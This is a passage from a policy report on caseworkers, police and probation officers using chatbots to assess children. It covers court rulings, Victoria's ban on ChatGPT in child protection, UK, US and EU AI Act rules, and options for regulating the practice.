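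The conversation may no longer exist or, as in Victoria, may be out of the agency's reach. OpenAI normally erases a chat within about 30 days of the user deleting it. In 2025 a federal judge hearing newspapers' copyright claims ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until that September. A public defender with a hearing next week has little chance of winning such an order. If the police lose or delete evidence that might have helped a defendant, *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) provides a constitutional remedy only when they acted in bad faith, and an officer's routine weekly deletion of her chats would probably not qualify.

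If a record of the conversation survives, courts can treat it like any other document. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), an adult fraud case, a federal judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude.

Courts have barely begun to rule on official documents that a language model helped to write. The closest example is *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a 2025 case about immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. Judge Sara Ellis noted in a footnote that body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report's narrative from a brief description and several images. She wrote that using ChatGPT for such reports undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage. Ellis did not decide in the footnote whether such a report is admissible, and an appeals court had already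 suspended her order in the case as too broad. The footnote still suggests that lawyers could challenge such reports by comparing them with recordings.

The Victorian case produced no such ruling either, because the department withdrew the report and the Children's Court never had to decide how much weight to give an AI-written assessment. Juvenile and child protection courts usually sit in private, so other judges may have dealt with the question without lawyers elsewhere hearing of it.

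Nobody can cross-examine the model, so the lawyer would have to question the officer. This can work well for facts. He could ask what she saw that justified "an escalating pattern of violence", and she would have to name the punch and the two street fights or admit that the phrase was not hers. He could ask the officer who attended the scene whether the words "in order to take his phone" came from a witness or from the drafting software. The questions are less useful if the officer has read the draft so often that she remembers its version of events. The court must also allow the questions, and the officer may never have to testify at disposition, where the report about Dean matters most.

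## Rules for using language models in decisions about children

Few disputes over these tools reach a judge, so a child's protection depends mostly on the rules that agencies set for their own staff. Agencies that adopted youth risk instruments built up a fairly standard set of controls. Almost none of them exists for an informal consultation:

| Control on a youth instrument | What it is for | A chatbot on an officer's phone |
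|---|---|---|
| Authorised purpose | Stops staff using a detention form to decide a sentence | The officer can ask anything |
| Trained users | Gets different officers to score the same child alike | No training for this task |
| Manual | Defines each item and lets a lawyer check the scoring | None |
| Local validation | Shows whether "low risk" is true of the agency's own children | None |
| Reassessment date | Stops an old rating outliving the facts | The answer never expires |
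| Recorded overrides | Shows how often staff depart from the score, and in which direction | Edits leave no trace |
| Limits on using interview answers as evidence | Lets a child answer honestly without helping to convict himself | No rule written for chatbots |

Limits on how interview answers can be used matter because a good assessment includes questions that could lead a child to incriminate himself. To score Dean properly, his officer has to ask about drugs, friends and fights that the police never heard of. If his answers could help to convict him, a sensible lawyer would tell him to keep quiet, and the officer would have little to score. The Juvenile Law Center, a legal organisation in Philadelphia, made this argument in 2007. A 2008 Pennsylvania law stops prosecutors from using what a child says in a court-related assessment to prove that he committed the offence. The same protection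 ought to cover a chatbot's summary of the interview. But if a model merges Dean's answers with the police file and writes that he "has been in several fights", a prosecutor can't tell which fights came from the interview.

The controls on forms have often failed, as with the frequent overrides in Nebraska and the SAVRY assessments that went unchallenged for years in Washington, D.C. People could discover these failures because each agency had chosen a form and kept the results. An agency that doesn't know its staff are using a chatbot can't test it or train them to use it.

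### The order in Victoria

When the Victorian child protection worker drafted the report about the doll, the department had no rule on ChatGPT. It told the regulator, OVIC, that it had relied on its policy on acceptable use of technology, online privacy and security courses, its values, the public service code of conduct and human rights law. It had also held three briefings in May 2023, but only for managers. OVIC found that nobody could learn from any of these whether to use ChatGPT on a child's case.

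In October 2023, the department issued specific guidance telling staff not to use the tools for complex or sensitive queries, such as those about child protection. It also told them to weigh the risks and benefits for themselves, which OVIC thought weakened the message. Managers promoted the guidance in newsletters and emails. About 500 people attended each of two lunchtime sessions on AI, but the speakers talked mostly about phishing and hackers. The department still couldn't see what staff typed into the tools, and OVIC concluded that in child protection the risks were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone".

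Its compliance notice of September 2024 required the department to:

- tell child protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools for official work;
- block fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini;
- scan regularly for new tools of the same kind and block those too;
- keep child protection staff off Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside an organisation's own systems;
- report on how well all this worked in March and September of 2025 and 2026.

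Ignoring the notice would have been a criminal offence. The department could ask to have a block lifted, but only with "the highest standards of verifiable evidence" that its other safeguards were good enough.

The blocks, the scans and the Copilot restriction had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, while the direction to staff has no end date. There appears to be no published account of what the four monitoring reports found, nor any public sign of a new order. OVIC's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes the notice but gives no results. Without published results, outsiders can't learn from Victoria's ban, the most useful test so far of whether banning chatbots works in child protection.

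The remaining guidance is general and covers the whole state government. The regulator, OVIC, revised it in June 2026. Under *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), staff should not enter personal information into free public tools, or use them to assess people or make decisions about them. In one of its invented examples, a teacher pastes a term's notes on a pupil into a chatbot to draft an email to the parents. She dislikes the tone and generates the email again. The new version changes the opinion of the pupil as well as the tone, and she sends it.

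The rules for tools that an organisation buys and runs in its own secure systems are looser. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) asks organisations to "be careful" where the result may significantly affect someone, including in early steps that influence a decision, such as research and summaries of evidence. It also recommends a separate privacy assessment for each use or unit, and accepts that some units should perhaps have no such tool. In one example, a complaints officer uses a tool to cut a woman's 20-page complaint to two pages. The summary plays down the harm she suffered, the department accused of causing it offers her $1,000 instead of the $20,000 she asked for, and the regulator closes the case.

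Other Victorian rules also depend on which tool staff use. The Victorian Government tells staff to prefer approved tools and to put only publicly available information into any others. For schools, the Department of Education's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires parents to opt in before a school uses a tool that needs more personal information than a pupil's school email address and a password. These rules protect privacy but do little to ensure that an answer about a child is good. A secure tool could still give Dean's officer an untested opinion without breaching a privacy rule, unless someone judged the opinion inaccurate.

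Agencies also know little about how individual staff use generative AI. In 2024 the regulator, OVIC, asked public bodies how they used it. According to OVIC's *Question on notice*, a set of answers to a parliamentary inquiry, they generally knew about their official projects but much less about staff who used AI websites on their own initiative.

### Britain and the United States

British councils bought AI note-taking tools before national rules existed. In March 2026 the UK government asked councils in England for evidence and admitted in *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it had limited information on how they used AI. An earlier government-funded project on social workers' workload produced no specific AI resources because the technology was changing so quickly, according to Research in Practice.

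The first national AI guidance for both children's and adult social care in England came out on 20 November 2026. It covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The department's examples of good uses include transcribing, summarising case notes, searching complex case histories and "identifying gaps in support". Identifying gaps in support is advice on what a family needs, though the department presents it as a way to save time.

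The department's main evidence is a pilot in adult social care in Swindon, where staff spent 63 per cent less time on administration. The average assessment conversation also fell from 90 minutes to 30. Social workers may no longer have had to pause to write, or they may have learned less about the person they were assessing. The announcement contains no figure for errors.

Scotland's guidance is at an earlier stage. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) was sent to health boards and councils in August. The Scottish Social Services Council has published some basic principles and, in *Safe use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, asks staff how they use the tools so that it can write fuller guidance. In England, the Department for Education recommends that school staff keep personal data out of generative AI tools. A school that finds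 it strictly necessary to enter such data must comply with data protection law.

In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice published a nonbinding framework in March 2026 to help agencies decide whether to buy and use an AI tool. Three case studies followed in September, on drafting police reports, on public defenders and on classifying prisoners in state corrections. The council's task force points out that the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and on whom. That is a good reason to add a study set in a juvenile court, which the task force has not produced.

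Utah and California have binding laws on the use of AI in police reports. Under Utah's law, passed in 2025, a report written partly by generative AI must carry a notice, and the officer must certify that he has checked it. Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, each page must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the contents. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the tool and which footage it drew on.

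The duty to keep drafts is the most valuable part for a child. If Dean lived in California and the report described him punching the classmate "in order to take his phone", someone could check whether the software or the officer wrote those words. His lawyer would still have to persuade a court to grant access to the draft. Both laws cover only police reports, not a caseworker's court report or a teacher's behaviour plan.

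### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, treats crime prediction more strictly than any of these rules. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human's assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, where verifiable facts already link that person to it. The ban would probably apply if AI had compiled a list like Pasco County's, which could flag a pupil for one D grade or a parent's imprisonment. It would probably not cover a question about Dean that starts from the punch, because the punch is a fact about an offence.

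Such a question would probably still fall into the Act's "high-risk" category, which includes tools that police use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, provided the assessment is not based solely on profiling. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to supervise the systems. In education, the category covers admissions, grading, placing pupils at a suitable level and watching for cheating. The category does not list behaviour plans, threat assessments or child protection assessments.

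The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses described here, so a tool already on sale may not meet them.

Under the Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose its maker did not intend takes on the supplier's duties. A police force whose officers routinely asked a chatbot which boys would reoffend could therefore become responsible for testing and documenting it, which few forces could do. The rule gives managers a strong reason to forbid the practice, but it may also discourage them from checking whether officers are doing it.

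### Banning questions about identifiable children

The case for a ban is that nobody has shown that a language model's answers about a child are reliable, a bad answer can do severe harm, and the child has no say. A ban is also easy to explain. The Victorian worker was open with colleagues about using ChatGPT. Staff who are that open about it probably don't think it is forbidden, and a clear rule would have stopped many of them.

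A block on the department's network would not have stopped everyone, because a worker could still have used a phone on another network. OVIC also left out AI features built into ordinary search engines, so a worker could have typed a question about a child into a search box and read the AI's summary. Use that continues despite a ban is also harder to find. An officer who knows that she is breaking a rule will not save her question or mention it to her manager, so Dean's lawyer will have even fewer records to request.

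In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, tried to enforce a ban by telling police that they would not accept reports written with help from AI, partly because officers certify their reports under penalty of perjury. A juvenile court could similarly require probation officers to submit a signed statement with each report certifying that AI did not help write it. Some would lie, but officers will find it harder to sign a false statement to a judge than to ignore an emailed policy.

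The word "identifiable" is also a problem. OVIC points out that removing names may not be enough, because the remaining details can reveal who someone is. A local reader would soon recognise the boy who plays football, whose mother works nights, and who injured a classmate badly enough to need stitches. Even if the officer disguised him completely, she would still get an untested opinion and might act on it. A ban meant to prevent bad decisions as well as leaks has to cover questions about any real child, identifiable or not.

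### Allowing drafting but not judgment

Supporters of this position can point out that social workers in Britain have regained hours of their week, and that a worker who was in the room can correct a mistake in the notes. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. A system in a listed field can avoid the high-risk duties if it only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already completed, provided it does not profile anyone. The Act's preamble gives the example of improving the tone of a document someone has already drafted.

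The Victorian worker claimed to be doing something close to this, and the report still understated the danger to the child. Summaries raise the same problem, so OVIC counts them among the steps that can shape a decision.

Agencies could instead let staff use a model for appointment letters, translations and lists of dates, but require them to write the sections on risks, strengths and recommendations themselves. A manager can check this rule more easily than one about "judgment", because she knows which sections to ask about. An agency could also require officers to complete the risk form before they open a drafting tool. Dean's 13 points would then be on file before any software described him as "increasingly aggressive", although the phrase could still influence the judge.

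The rule would reduce the time saved, because the sections staff would have to write themselves are often the slow ones. Overworked staff would be tempted to use the model for those sections anyway. The rule would work best in a purchased tool that leaves those fields blank. If officers used their own phones, it would depend on their honesty, as a ban does.

### Building tested tools

Officers will keep asking language models about children, so an agency could give them a tool that asks for the same facts every time, puts a fixed question to a fixed model and logs the answer. Managers could then see which officers use it and for which children, compare its errors by race, and give the record to a defence lawyer. None of the other positions would produce this information.

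The tests are hard to pay for. A county that handles 300 children a year would need almost seven years to collect the known outcomes of about 2,000 children that a precise test requires, and companies release new versions of their models several times a year. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* notes that even buying customised AI tools is too expensive for many care providers.

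An agency can avoid constant retesting by running a small model on its own computers and updating it rarely, but it then has to pay for equipment and security. If agencies use models that change often, a state could assemble several thousand old case files with known outcomes and test each new version on them. The tests would cost very little to run, and most of the money would go on collecting the files, removing identifying details and replacing old cases as policing changes. The state would also have to keep the files away from AI companies, whose models might otherwise learn the outcomes in training.

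States could most plausibly pay for the tests, because most of them already have a statewide risk form. Vendors could also pay, but the dispute over Baird's study showed how hard it is to trust tests run by people with a stake in the result. The gain in accuracy from using a language model might be small, because nothing yet suggests that one would do much better than the established instruments given the same facts.

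A more limited tool would be easier to test. The model could search Dean's file for evidence on each item of the form and quote it, and the officer would decide whether to mark the item. An agency would test this by comparing the model's findings with those of trained assessors on a few hundred files. The agency would not need to know what the children did later, so it could test each new version within weeks.

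### Not predicting individual children at all

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make the most thorough case for this position in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and then base decisions on the predictions. They examined eight such systems closely, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's hotline score, and found seven recurring flaws. Most have a counterpart in the record on children:

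- a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with the boys whose mentors made them look low-risk;
- the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as arrests differ from offences;
- the people a tool scores differ from those it learned from, as Florida's probationers differed from Washington State's;
- nobody can predict some social outcomes well, with any method;
- technical fixes do not remove unequal errors between groups, as in the Catalan data;
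- people have no effective way to contest the result;
- people may change their behaviour to suit the score, as when Nebraska police asked how to alter a citation.

Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws undermine the developers' own justification for the systems, which is that they are accurate, fair and efficient. They would treat such a system as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. Dean's YLS/CMI score falls outside their definition because every item counts for one point and the weights were not set by machine learning, but several of the criticisms still apply.

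The position is most convincing when an agency wants to offer help. Wisconsin could have used facts about schools to direct support, with a modest loss of precision and without labelling any pupil. The position is weakest when an official has to decide what happens to a particular child. An officer deciding whether Dean goes home tonight will form a view of what he might do, whether or not she writes down a number. Probation officers in Louisiana and Pennsylvania expected much less reoffending once they had a form, so abolishing the forms could bring back their higher estimates.

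Legislators could narrow that choice with rules about conduct, such as requiring officers to send every child home unless police have charged him with one of a short list of serious violent offences. Writing the list still requires prediction, but about types of offence rather than individual children, and a lawyer can dispute it in public. The rule would also ignore whatever makes a particular boy safer or more dangerous than the charge suggests. If a legislature abolished the forms but left officers free to consult chatbots, officers would lose the predictions that researchers have tested and could still rely on untested ones.
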